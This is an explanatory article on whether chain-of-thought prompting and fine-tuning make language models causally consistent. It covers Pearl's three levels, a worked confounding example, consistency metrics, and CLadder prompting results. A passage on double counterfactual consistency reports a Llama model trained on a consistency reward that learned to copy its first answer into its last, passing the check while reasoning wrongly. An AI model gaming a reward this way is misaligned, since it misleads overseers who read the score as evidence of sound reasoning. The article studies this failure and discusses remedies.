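# Do chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning make language models causally consistent?

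## What is causal consistency, and how do the three levels of causal question differ?

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. People often ask them about cause and effect, such as whether a medicine works, what a higher price would do to sales, or whether an accident was avoidable. A language model is causally consistent if its answers to related causal questions can all be true under a single causal model, which is an account of what affects what. A correct answer can still contradict the language model's answers to related questions.

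Researchers use prompting and fine-tuning to raise language models' scores on tests of causal reasoning. Prompting changes the request, usually by asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning trains the model further on causal problems. The source of the higher scores is disputed. The model may have worked through the causal relations described in the question, or it may have repeated a familiar claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, that happened to be the correct answer.

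### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the usual classification of causal questions, which has three levels (*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018). Association questions concern what people see together, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention questions concern the effects of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache or what banning cigarettes would do. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened had things been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

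*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions usually look forward and counterfactual questions look back. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Intervening to guess tails instead of heads has no effect on your expected winnings. The counterfactual question takes into account that you guessed heads and lost, so the answer is that you would have won the 10,000 dollars if you had guessed tails.

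The levels form a hierarchy because a causal model sufficient to answer counterfactual questions is also sufficient to answer the other two kinds, but not the reverse. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to double a price. Its sales records are not enough to predict what will happen, since customers may react to the change itself. The shop could find out with an experiment, but an experiment cannot answer a counterfactual question such as what would have happened to the patients who received a drug if they had not received it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level without added assumptions.

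Research on language models does not always use these words in Pearl's sense. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of causal reasoning about concrete situations, uses "intervention" for any action that a text introduces, and the task is to predict the action's likely outcome. In Pearl's sense, an intervention is a change to the process that generates the data. The example of the patients below shows why that matters.

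### From association to intervention

Suppose a disease has a severe and a mild form. Doctors give a treatment to most patients with the severe form and to few with the mild form.

| Form of disease | Share of patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Here the three arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

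A structural causal model adds the rules by which each variable gets its value. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as four things: background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; the variables V that the model explains; a set of functions F, one for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. With S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery, the functions for the patients are:

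S = f_S(U_S)

T = f_T(S, U_T)

R = f_R(S, T, U_R)

Each U is a noise term that stands for everything else that affects its variable, such as the doctor's habits (U_T) or the patient's constitution (U_R).

The associational question is whether treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. Suppose 50 of 100 patients receive the treatment, 40 of them severely ill and 10 mildly ill. Of these, 16 severe cases and 9 mild cases recover, a total of 25 out of 50, or 50%. The untreated group has 10 severe cases, of whom 2 recover, and 40 mild cases, of whom 32 recover, a total of 34 out of 50, or 68%. The treated patients recover less often because their group contains most of the severe cases, even though the treatment raises the chance of recovery in both forms of the disease.

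To ask about an intervention, Pearl's notation uses the do-operator. The expression do(T = treated) means that one deletes the function f_T and sets T to "treated" for everyone, leaving the other functions as they were. In the graph, this removes the arrow from severity to treatment. The backdoor formula then gives the chance of recovery:

P(R | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(R | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s)

If everyone receives the treatment, recovery is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 65%. If nobody does, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%. The associational calculation averages the same recovery rates with different weights:

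P(R | T = t) = Σₛ P(R | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s | T = t)

Because severe cases make up 80% of treated patients but only half of all patients, a treatment with a benefit of 15 percentage points appears to cause a harm of 18.

As Wang and colleagues explain, the formula is valid only if the variables one adjusts for block every backdoor path and none of them is an effect of the treatment. A backdoor path is a route through the graph that starts at the treatment along an arrow pointing into it, which in this example is treatment ← severity → recovery. Adjusting for a symptom that doctors measured a week after treatment could therefore create bias. The data must also contain both treated and untreated patients in each group. If nobody had recorded severity, the formula couldn't be used here.

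Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an example constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The doctors in the example prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that develops only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, and these are the people the drug helps.

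### A counterfactual about one patient

Now take a severely ill patient who received the treatment and recovered. Would this patient have recovered without it?

Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to update the distribution of the noise terms, which represent the hidden circumstances of the case. Action changes the model as the question supposes, here by setting T to "untreated". Prediction computes the outcome in the changed model with the updated noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, work with the same kind of case, a patient who got a drug and survived, and show that the answer depends on how the outcome function uses its noise, which the probabilities do not determine.

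Suppose that the same hidden number, U_R, determines whether a patient recovers with treatment and without it. U_R is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if it is no higher than the recovery rate for their severity and treatment. In the abduction step, we infer that U_R lies between 0 and 0.4, because the patient was severely ill and recovered under treatment. In the action step, we change T to "untreated", which lowers the recovery rate to 0.2. In the prediction step, we calculate the chance that U_R is no higher than 0.2, which is 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

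Suppose instead that each patient has two unrelated numbers, one that decides the outcome with treatment and one that decides it without. We can then learn about the first number from a treated patient's recovery, but not about the second. Abduction therefore doesn't affect the answer, which is 20%, the recovery rate of untreated severe cases.

It is also possible that the patients who respond best to the treatment would do worst without it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) models a medical dose with this kind of reversed order, and shows that the model fits the same trial results as one that keeps patients in the same order at every dose. To compare the three assumptions, we can group the severely ill by how they would fare in each case.

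| Assumption about the noise | Recover either way | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | Recover neither way | Answer for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Independent noise | 8% | 32% | 12% | 48% | 20% |
| Opposed thresholds | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |

Every row gives 40% recovery with treatment and 20% without. A randomised trial of any size cannot show which row is correct, because we see each patient's outcome either with treatment or without it, never both. But a lower bound that Bareinboim and colleagues cite implies that at least 20% of the severely ill (40% minus 20%) recover only if treated. So at most 50% of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered anyway.

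In a more extreme example, Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which a trial would find that a treatment has no effect. Yet one model implies that a treated patient who died would certainly have died without the treatment too, while the other implies that the patient would certainly have lived.

The shared-threshold row can be justified by monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment that helps on average harms nobody. Oberst and Sontag consider such assumptions plausible but untestable. With independent noise, 12% of severely ill patients would recover only if untreated, which is believable for a drug with dangerous side effects but hard to believe for a harmless one. De Lara says analysts should state their choice of row openly and keep it separate from what experiments can establish. The statistician Philip Dawid, whom De Lara cites, would rather limit causal analysis to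 interventions and called counterfactuals of this kind "metaphysical". The argument for keeping them is that people need them, for example when a court asks whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action, or when someone wants to know whether a decision harmed a particular person.

A question that gives a language model only the percentages in the first table has no single correct counterfactual answer. The question must also state the mechanism or the assumption. Otherwise, a grader may mark 20% as an error when it is the right answer under independent noise.

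### Consistency and accuracy

In the formal treatment of Bareinboim and colleagues, a fully specified structural causal model determines whether any statement at the three levels (associations, interventions and counterfactuals) is true or false. A set of answers is causally consistent if at least one structural causal model makes all of them true.

Suppose a language model gives four answers about the patients. Severity comes before treatment, and the treatment does not change it. The treatment helps both the severely ill and the mildly ill. Treated patients recover 50% of the time and untreated patients 68%. Treating everyone instead of no one would lower recovery from 68% to 50%. Only the last answer is wrong, and the language model would get full marks on a test that covered only the observed recovery rates. But no causal model fits all four answers. If the treatment does not change severity,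 its overall effect is an average of a 20-point gain and a 10-point gain, so it cannot lower recovery.

Counterfactual answers can be inconsistent with each other even when each is defensible alone. Suppose a language model estimates the chance that severely ill patients who were treated would have recovered without treatment. It answers 50% for those who recovered and 20% for those who did not. The first answer is correct under a shared threshold, and the second is correct under independent noise. Of 100 treated severe cases, 40 recovered and 60 did not, so the two answers imply that 20 + 12 = 32 would have recovered untreated, but the recovery rate for untreated severe cases is only 20%. A shared threshold would require an answer of 0% for the patients who did not recover, and independent noise would require 20% for both groups.

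A language model can also be consistently wrong. For example, it could reverse one arrow in the causal graph, so that the treatment causes severe disease, while all the observed percentages stay the same. In this mistaken causal model, 80% of patients would be severely ill and 50% would recover if everyone were treated, compared with 20% and 68% if no one were. The language model would advise against the treatment and explain that the harm from worsening the disease outweighs the direct benefit. Its answers would be consistent because they all describe one causal model, but that model is wrong for these patients.

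A model that answers every question about a case correctly is therefore consistent on that case. A good average over unrelated questions does not imply consistency, which can only be tested by asking several linked questions about the same case. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), an ideal language model answering such questions would recognise that an intervention has changed the causal context, and then reason coherently within the changed context.

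Wang and colleagues distinguish causal consistency from two other technical meanings of "consistency" in this field, neither of which is a property of a language model's answers. In causal inference, the word often means the assumption that a person who received a treatment has the same outcome they would have had if someone had assigned them that treatment. In statistics, a consistent estimator approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

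### Prompting, training and two explanations of a gain

A chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, because the prompt asks for them or because it was trained to. In the patient example, a good chain would identify severity as a confounder, write down the backdoor formula, insert the four recovery rates and arrive at 65% and 50%.

Supervised fine-tuning follows the general training on text. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as refining the language model on labelled examples of a specific task. The model learns to imitate the given answers, which may be results alone or complete worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead generates its own solutions, and a program rewards it when the final answer is correct.

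Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train language models on questions about structural causal models with ten variables. In their main comparison, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to output the final probabilities directly, while in reinforcement learning the model wrote out its reasoning first. Four fifths of the reward depended on whether the final probabilities matched the exact solution to about two decimal places, and one fifth on whether the scoring program could read the answer. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so a faulty derivation that ended in the right number scored as well as a sound one.

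Lu and colleagues also point out that the order of difficulty can change when a question supplies the complete causal model. The levels normally differ in the knowledge they require, but here only the calculation remains, and an association can require more calculation than an intervention. In the patient example, the associational answer requires working out that 80% of the treated are severely ill, whereas the interventional answer uses the 50% given in the question.

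When prompting or training raises a language model's score, the model may have become better at structural inference, which means deriving the answer from the causal graph and the data in the question. Or it may be relying on narrative plausibility, which is how well an answer fits a familiar story, regardless of what the question states. The story that medicine helps sick people is enough to get the direction of the interventional answer right for the patients, without any arithmetic. The same story gives the wrong direction for the association, and it would also give the wrong direction for the intervention if someone changed the table so that the treatment did harm. Wu and colleagues report an early form of this suspicion, that language models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal knowledge from their training text without reasoning about it.

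Ordinary test scores cannot show whether a language model has learned causal inference or relies on word associations. Yu and Zhou (2026) make this point in *Caliper* about CLadder, a widely used set of roughly 10,000 yes/no questions that covers all three levels. Larger language models score higher on CLadder, but every question combines a causal structure with everyday wording, so the higher scores could come from causal inference or from stronger associations with words like "smoking" and "cancer". Yu and Zhou therefore replace the variable names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ and leave the causal graph and the numbers unchanged. A language model that reasons from the structure should give the same answers as before.

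Fine-tuning can also teach a language model a shortcut, which is a rule that produces correct answers on a particular dataset without the inference that the questions are meant to require. Zhao and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests may reward shortcuts, and that final-answer accuracy makes it hard to tell why a language model fails. If every training problem with two groups of patients called for the backdoor formula, a language model could learn to apply the formula whenever it met two groups. It would correctly answer 65% and 50% for the patients above, but it would give the same figures for a disease that the treatment makes worse, where the correct figures are 50% and 68%.

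## How can causal consistency be measured apart from accuracy?

Most causal tests score each answer separately, but a causal conclusion about a case usually depends on two answers. A doctor who says that a treatment cured a patient is claiming that the patient recovered and would not have recovered without the treatment. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* that a language model could score 50% by getting exactly one of these two facts right for every patient, yet never reach a correct conclusion about a cure.

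### Scoring the factual and counterfactual answers together

Pearl defines necessity and sufficiency for single cases. A cause was necessary for an effect if both occurred and the effect would not have occurred without the cause. A cause would have been sufficient if neither occurred and the effect would have followed had the cause been present. Over many cases, these become two probabilities:

PN = P(Y_x′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

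PS = P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′)

X is the cause and Y is the effect. The values x and y mean "present", and x′ and y′ mean "absent". Y_x′ is the value Y would take if someone removed the cause. For the severely ill patients described earlier, PN is the chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the treatment. PN is 50% under a shared threshold and 80% under independent noise.

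González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, used these probabilities to test language models. They asked the models many factual and counterfactual questions, calculated the PN and PS that the answers implied, and compared them with the true values. But errors in different cases can cancel out, so wrong answers can still produce the right probability. Hüyük and colleagues therefore compare the answers with the truth case by case.

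Their necessity inconsistency rate (N-IR) gives each case one of three labels. If cause and effect both occurred, the label is "necessary" or "not necessary", depending on the counterfactual. If either was absent, the label is "not relevant". The rate is the share of cases in which the label that follows from the language model's answers differs from the true one. Three more rates work the same way for the remaining combinations. With treatment as the cause and recovery as the effect, they are:

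| Rate | Patients it concerns | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (N-IR) | Treated, recovered | Would the patient have stayed ill without treatment? |
| Sufficiency (S-IR) | Untreated, stayed ill | Would the patient have recovered with treatment? |
| Absent necessity (AN-IR) | Treated, stayed ill | Would the patient have recovered without treatment? |
| Absent sufficiency (AS-IR) | Untreated, recovered | Would the patient have stayed ill with treatment? |

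Suppose four patients, A to D, all received a treatment and recovered, and the question gives enough information about the mechanism to determine what would have happened without the treatment. We ask two language models whether each patient recovered and whether the patient would have recovered untreated.

| Patient | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, no: necessary | no, no: not relevant | no, yes: not relevant |
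| B | yes, no: necessary | yes, yes: not necessary | no, yes: not relevant |
| C | yes, yes: not necessary | yes, no: necessary | yes, yes: not necessary |
| D | yes, yes: not necessary | no, yes: not relevant | yes, yes: not necessary |

Each model gets two of the four factual questions and two of the four counterfactual questions wrong, so they have the same accuracy. Model 1 assigns the wrong label to every patient, so its N-IR is 100%. Model 2 mislabels only patients A and B, so its N-IR is 50%. PN would rank the models in the opposite order. The true PN is 50%, and Model 1's answers also give 50% because it labels one patient "necessary" and one "not necessary", while Model 2's answers give 0%.

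Hüyük and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated three sets of answers with equal average error. In the first set, all the mistakes were in the counterfactual answers. In the second, factual and counterfactual mistakes occurred independently. In the third, each case had either two right answers or two wrong ones. The first set, which had perfect factual answers, looked best on PN and PS by coincidence. The third set looked best on the inconsistency rates, even compared with sets that had considerably fewer errors.

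The average of the four rates is easy to misread. It can never exceed 50%, because every patient is either treated or untreated, and two of the rates cannot count an error for that patient. A wrong factual answer counts in two rates, while a wrong counterfactual answer counts in one, and only if the factual answer is right. In the example, AN-IR is 50% for both models because each wrongly answers that two treated patients stayed ill. The averages are 37.5% for Model 1 and 25% for Model 2.

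Hüyük and colleagues say they measure causal consistency, but they compare answers with the truth, not with each other. Any pair of yes-or-no answers about one patient fits some causal model. A language model that answered as if the treatment never mattered would say that all four patients recovered and would have recovered anyway. Those answers don't contradict each other, yet their N-IR is 50%. The rates are best seen as a stricter kind of accuracy, in which answers about a case count as correct only if they lead to the right causal conclusion. Hüyük and colleagues also use the rates as a training signal (see the discussion of fine-tuning for results).

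The rates have practical limits too. They require causes and effects that are either present or absent, and the true counterfactual for every case. They also take a lot of computation, so *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applied N-IR and S-IR to only 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic stories. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had the lowest rates and had also been the most accurate.

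### Comparing a language model's answers with each other

To detect a contradiction without knowing the truth, one needs quantities that must be equal in any causal model of the case. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, found such quantities in causal chains. Suppose X affects Y only through C, nothing unobserved confounds the relations, and no cause ever prevents its effect. Let PNS be the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the effect occurs with the cause and does not occur without it. Then:

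PNS(X→Y) = PNS(X→C) × PNS(C→Y)

Maasch and colleagues score internal consistency, which is agreement among a language model's answers, separately from external validity, which is agreement with the truth. Suppose a model's answers imply 0.8 for the first link in a causal chain, 0.5 for the second and 0.6 for the whole chain. At least one of these values is wrong, because the value for the whole chain should be the product of the links, 0.4. Answers that imply 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 are consistent, whether or not they are correct. A model can therefore be valid and consistent, valid but inconsistent, consistent but invalid, or neither. It can be valid but inconsistent if it is right about most of the quantities but wrong about one that the others determine.

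Maasch and colleagues tested seven language models on a puzzle about a party where each guest's happiness depends on the number of candies received and on whether certain other guests are happy. From yes-or-no answers they computed 1,000 estimates of each quantity, and they required 90% of the estimates to lie within a relative error of 10%. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was right more than 77% of the time on average about the parts of the chain and more than 95% of the time about the products of those parts, but it was never right when asked directly about the whole chain. Its answers about the parts thus implied a correct value that its direct answer contradicted. In some of its written solutions it left out a direct cause, and in others it stopped partway along the graph. Only o1 was valid and consistent throughout. Maasch and colleagues present the puzzle as a demonstration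 of the method, and one puzzle is not enough to rank language models in general.

The same check works outside causal reasoning. *Operadic consistency* (2026) splits a complex question into simpler ones, substitutes their answers, and compares the result with the language model's direct answer. The study covers seventeen models on five benchmarks, including GSM8K.

### Asking, intervening and undoing the intervention

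Chains of this kind are rare in ordinary questions. Lin, Xu and colleagues propose a check in *Better Think Thrice* that needs neither a chain nor a known counterfactual answer. They call it double counterfactual consistency. The language model answers a question, then invents a change to the question and answers the changed version. Next it invents a second change that reverses the first, and answers again. The last answer should equal the first:

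DCC(T, Z) = 1{Ŷ(T = 0, Z) = Ŷ′(T = 0, Z)}

T is 0 for the original premise and 1 for the changed one, and Z is the rest of the question. Ŷ is the model's initial answer, and Ŷ′ is its answer after the premise is changed and then changed back. The expression equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Its average over a dataset is the share of questions for which the answers match.

One of Lin and colleagues' questions concerns Pamela, who uses an ounce of sunscreen an hour, spends four hours a day outside for eight days, and buys eight-ounce bottles. She needs four bottles. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, changed the scenario so that she applied sunscreen every two hours, and correctly answered two bottles. To undo the change, it restored the hourly application but also doubled the size of the bottles, so it answered two again and failed the check. When the researchers removed the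 worked examples from the prompt, the same model answered four, then two, then four again.

Most of the six open models tested had higher accuracy than pass rates on GSM8K. On CruxEval, where the task is to predict the input or output of short Python functions, the pass rate was generally higher than accuracy. Both were low on MATH, a set of competition problems. Lin and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of GSM8K and can answer its problems without being able to reason about changes to them.

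The divergence shows that the check measures something other than accuracy, but memorisation is only one possible reason for it. A language model can pass with a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake at the beginning and the end. This alone could lift the pass rate above accuracy on CruxEval. A model can also fail because it wrote a poor reversal, as in the sunscreen problem, even if it would have answered a well-written one correctly. The scoring program compares answers as text, so it may also treat two spellings of the same number as a disagreement.

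Lin and colleagues also use the check to filter answers. The language model repeats the procedure until its first and last answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average, or about twelve answers per question, since each attempt contains three. They tested the filter on altered GSM8K problems from *RE-IMAGINE*, some with irrelevant information added and some with an extra condition that changes the solution. Accuracy rose substantially for most models. The exceptions were the Qwen models on problems with irrelevant information, where the worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy more than the filter raised it. On altered CruxEval problems, the filter helped the Llama models and hurt the others. On the original GSM8K, it gave little or no improvement over worked examples alone.

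It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the intervention. The baselines were a single direct query and a query with two worked examples. Neither involves repeated sampling, and answers that a language model gives repeatedly are more likely to be correct even without any mention of a counterfactual. A majority vote over twelve ordinary answers would have been a closer comparison.

The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model receives the reward when its first and last answers agree, so training doesn't require known correct answers, unlike reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On the altered GSM8K problems, this training improved accuracy slightly more than filtering did.

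### How a language model can pass without reasoning

A language model that ignored every intervention would always pass the check, because its first and last answers would match. On the sunscreen question, it would answer four all three times.

Researchers who build counterfactual image models, which redraw a picture as it would look if some feature were different, have faced the same problem. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) tests these models against three properties that hold in every causal model. Effectiveness means that setting a variable to a value makes it take that value. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Reversibility rules out multiple solutions caused by feedback loops, and in practice researchers test it by making a change and then undoing it. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling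 with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a program that always returned the original picture would be useless but would score perfectly on composition and reversibility, so only effectiveness would expose it. According to *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), effectiveness is usually the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires an independent way to tell whether the intervention worked.

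Double counterfactual consistency does not test effectiveness. Lin and colleagues argue that the last answer depends on the intermediate one, so agreement is indirect evidence that the intermediate answer was correct. The dependence is weak, because a language model that has restored the original question can solve it from scratch. If Qwen3's intermediate answer had been three bottles, its last answer could still have been four.

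Training adds a more direct way to pass the check without reasoning consistently. The language model writes all three answers in one continuous text, so it can earn the reward by copying the first answer into the last. Lin and colleagues report an example from Llama 3.2 3B, which they deliberately trained for longer than usual. In the question, Randolph is five years older than Sydney and will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older. Otherwise, his age counts as 0. The model treated Randolph's age, 55, as if it were at least 63, and answered 55 instead of 0. In the last step, it repeated the original change instead of reversing it and reasoned that Randolph would give a random number, but it still answered 55. The check counts this as consistent because the last answer matches the first.

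Lin and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to stop training early, before the model has learned to copy. The reward keeps rising as copying spreads, so someone must watch accuracy on problems with known answers to decide when to stop. The second is to generate the three steps as separate texts and give each step only the preceding answer, so that the first answer is hidden during the last step. This takes more computation and complicates training, so they recommend it only where the risk of shortcuts is high. Separate texts prevent copying, but a language model that does not respond to interventions would still pass.

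A tester has to know what the intermediate answer should be to catch that failure. Xu and colleagues obtain such answers automatically for GSM8K. Their system turns a question into a short Python program, changes a value in the program, and runs it to find the new answer. A language model then describes the change in words. They checked samples of the altered problems by hand and found fewer than 7% of any type faulty. A tester using this kind of intervention could require four, two and four in the sunscreen problem, but someone would have to supply the labelled counterfactuals that Lin and colleagues wanted to do without.

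### Edits that should not change the answer

A test of causal consistency must check more than whether the intermediate answer differs from the first, because language models also change their answers when an edit leaves the meaning intact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how often this happens with 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

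Yang and colleagues describe an edit to a prompt as a compound treatment, since it changes both the fact of interest and the wording. Isolating the effect of the fact requires subtracting the effect of a change in wording alone. The comparison edit must also be about as long as the edit under test. For one question about whether patients could manage their condition at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a short intervention with a long paraphrase would therefore understate the intervention's effect, and the reverse mismatch would overstate it.

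They then repeated an earlier analysis that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests against paraphrases of matching length were significant, and all 5 concerned emotionally coloured language and the smaller of two Llama models.

The method can still detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on answers to the same question. Their null results are weaker evidence because the repeated analysis used only 100 patient descriptions and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, both of which make a real effect harder to detect.

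Repeating an identical question is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. In the repeated analysis, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than random variation between identical queries, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases. The same concern applies to double counterfactual consistency, which Lin and colleagues compare with an accuracy score based on asking the identical question twice. That score accounts for random variation but not for sensitivity to new wording, and the final question in their procedure is always worded differently from the first. If a language model fails the check on 20% of questions and also changes its answer on 15% of the questions after a paraphrase of similar length, most of the failures may be unrelated to causal reasoning.

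## Does step-by-step prompting improve answers to causal questions?

In 2023, language models were clearly more accurate on causal questions when asked to write out their steps. Asking does little for newer models, which often work through a problem without being asked. The larger gains now come from prompts that spell out a solution method and from reasoning that models learn in training. Most of the evidence comes from CLadder, the yes/no questions in which Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with placeholders.

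### How CLadder builds its questions

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of computer-generated causal questions, in 2023. For each question, a program picks a causal graph with true-or-false variables, a set of probabilities and a type of query, then computes the correct answer from them. A text template turns the graph and the query into English. According to Xu and colleagues, the graphs cover common situations such as confounding, mediation (a cause that works through an intermediate variable) and collision (two causes that share an effect). Each question describes an imaginary world in which only the stated causal relations exist, so outside knowledge should not matter.

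Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, counts 10,112 questions: 3,160 about associations, 3,160 about interventions and 3,792 about counterfactuals. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, list the ten question types and the level of each. Researchers sort the types into levels differently. For example, Clarke and colleagues place questions about collisions under association, while Yu and Zhou place them under intervention. Scores by level are therefore only roughly comparable between papers.

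The stories come in three versions. *CounterBench* (2025), which introduces a harder set of counterfactual questions, reprints a simple example from CLadder. In it, blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the candle has wax. Would the room be dark if nobody had blown out the candle? The answer is no. The counterintuitive version replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother. The answer is still no, but everyday knowledge no longer helps. The nonsense version uses invented words such as "zory" and "gwet" for all the variables.

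CLadder includes several queries at different levels for each graph, so researchers could use it to test causal consistency. However, the prompt comparisons measure only accuracy.

### The six steps of CausalCoT

Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, which leads a language model through six steps. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reprints a CLadder question that illustrates the steps. In it, a CEO's decision whether to fire an employee influences a director and a manager, who may sign the termination letter. The manager and the director both influence whether the employee loses the job. When the CEO decides to fire, the chance of losing the job is 43% without the manager's signature and 81% with it. When the CEO decides against firing, the chances are 63% and 98%. The CEO decides to fire in 26% of cases. The model must say whether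 the manager's signature decreases the chance that the employee loses the job.

1. Extract the causal graph. The model lists every arrow: CEO → manager, CEO → director, manager → employee, director → employee.
2. Classify the query. The model chooses from a list of ten types. This question asks for an average treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes across all cases.
3. Formalise the query. With M for the manager's signature and E for the loss of the job, the difference is P(E = 1 | do(M = 1)) − P(E = 1 | do(M = 0)).
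4. Collect the data. The model copies the probabilities from the question, such as P(E = 1 | M = 1, C = 1) = 0.81, where C = 1 means that the CEO decides to fire.
5. Derive a formula that uses only these data. The CEO's decision is a confounder, because it influences the manager and, through the director, the employee. The backdoor formula gives Σ_c P(C = c) × [P(E = 1 | M = 1, C = c) − P(E = 1 | M = 0, C = c)].
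6. Calculate. The result is 0.26 × (0.81 − 0.43) + 0.74 × (0.98 − 0.63), or about 0.36.

The signature raises the chance by about 36 percentage points, so the answer is no. (The sample solution that Shrestha and colleagues print swaps the two groups of CEOs and gets 0.38, which gives the same answer.) A correct yes/no answer doesn't show that a model did the whole calculation. The signature raises the chance in both groups, so a model that ignored the 26% would also answer correctly.

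CausalCoT raised GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder from 62.03% to 70.40%. In the results by level, which Vamosi reprints, accuracy rose from 63.01% to 83.35% on association questions, but only from 62.82% to 67.47% on interventions and from 60.55% to 62.05% on counterfactuals. With each level weighted by its number of questions, about three quarters of the gain came from association questions, which require no causal inference in Pearl's sense.

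One possible reason is that chains of thought help with arithmetic. In another of the CLadder questions that Shrestha and colleagues reprint, the probability that a husband sets an alarm is 73%, the probability that he sets it and it rings is 40%, and the probability that he does not set it and it rings is 10%. To tell whether the alarm is more likely to ring when he has set it, a model has to compare 40/73 (55%) with 10/27 (37%), which takes two divisions but no causal formula. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. CLadder's interventional questions also involve arithmetic, but careful calculation does not help a model that has picked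 the wrong formula.

The gain was about 7 points on sensible stories, 10 on counterintuitive ones and 8 on nonsensical ones, so GPT-4 was not simply using the extra steps to recall what it knew about the world.

### Newer models gain less from the request

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They took 1,000 sensible CLadder questions, had GPT-4o write a counterintuitive and a nonsense version of each, then checked these versions by hand. They left out the questions that ask only which variables to adjust for, because those need no calculation.

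The researchers compared a plain prompt with several alternatives. One adds only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Self-consistency runs CausalCoT several times and takes the majority answer. CausalToT, which the researchers devised, has the model write three candidates for each of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, score them from 1 to 10 and continue with the best. In CausalPoT, which they also devised, the model writes a short program that uses DoWhy, a software library for causal inference. A computer runs the program, and the model bases its answer on the result.

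The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent. The three columns for the levels cover the sensible stories only.

| Prompt | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All sensible | All counterintuitive | All nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1 | 90.9 | 70.1 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.6 | 92.9 | 71.1 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 80.7 |
| CausalCoT | 93.1 | 88.3 | 65.3 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
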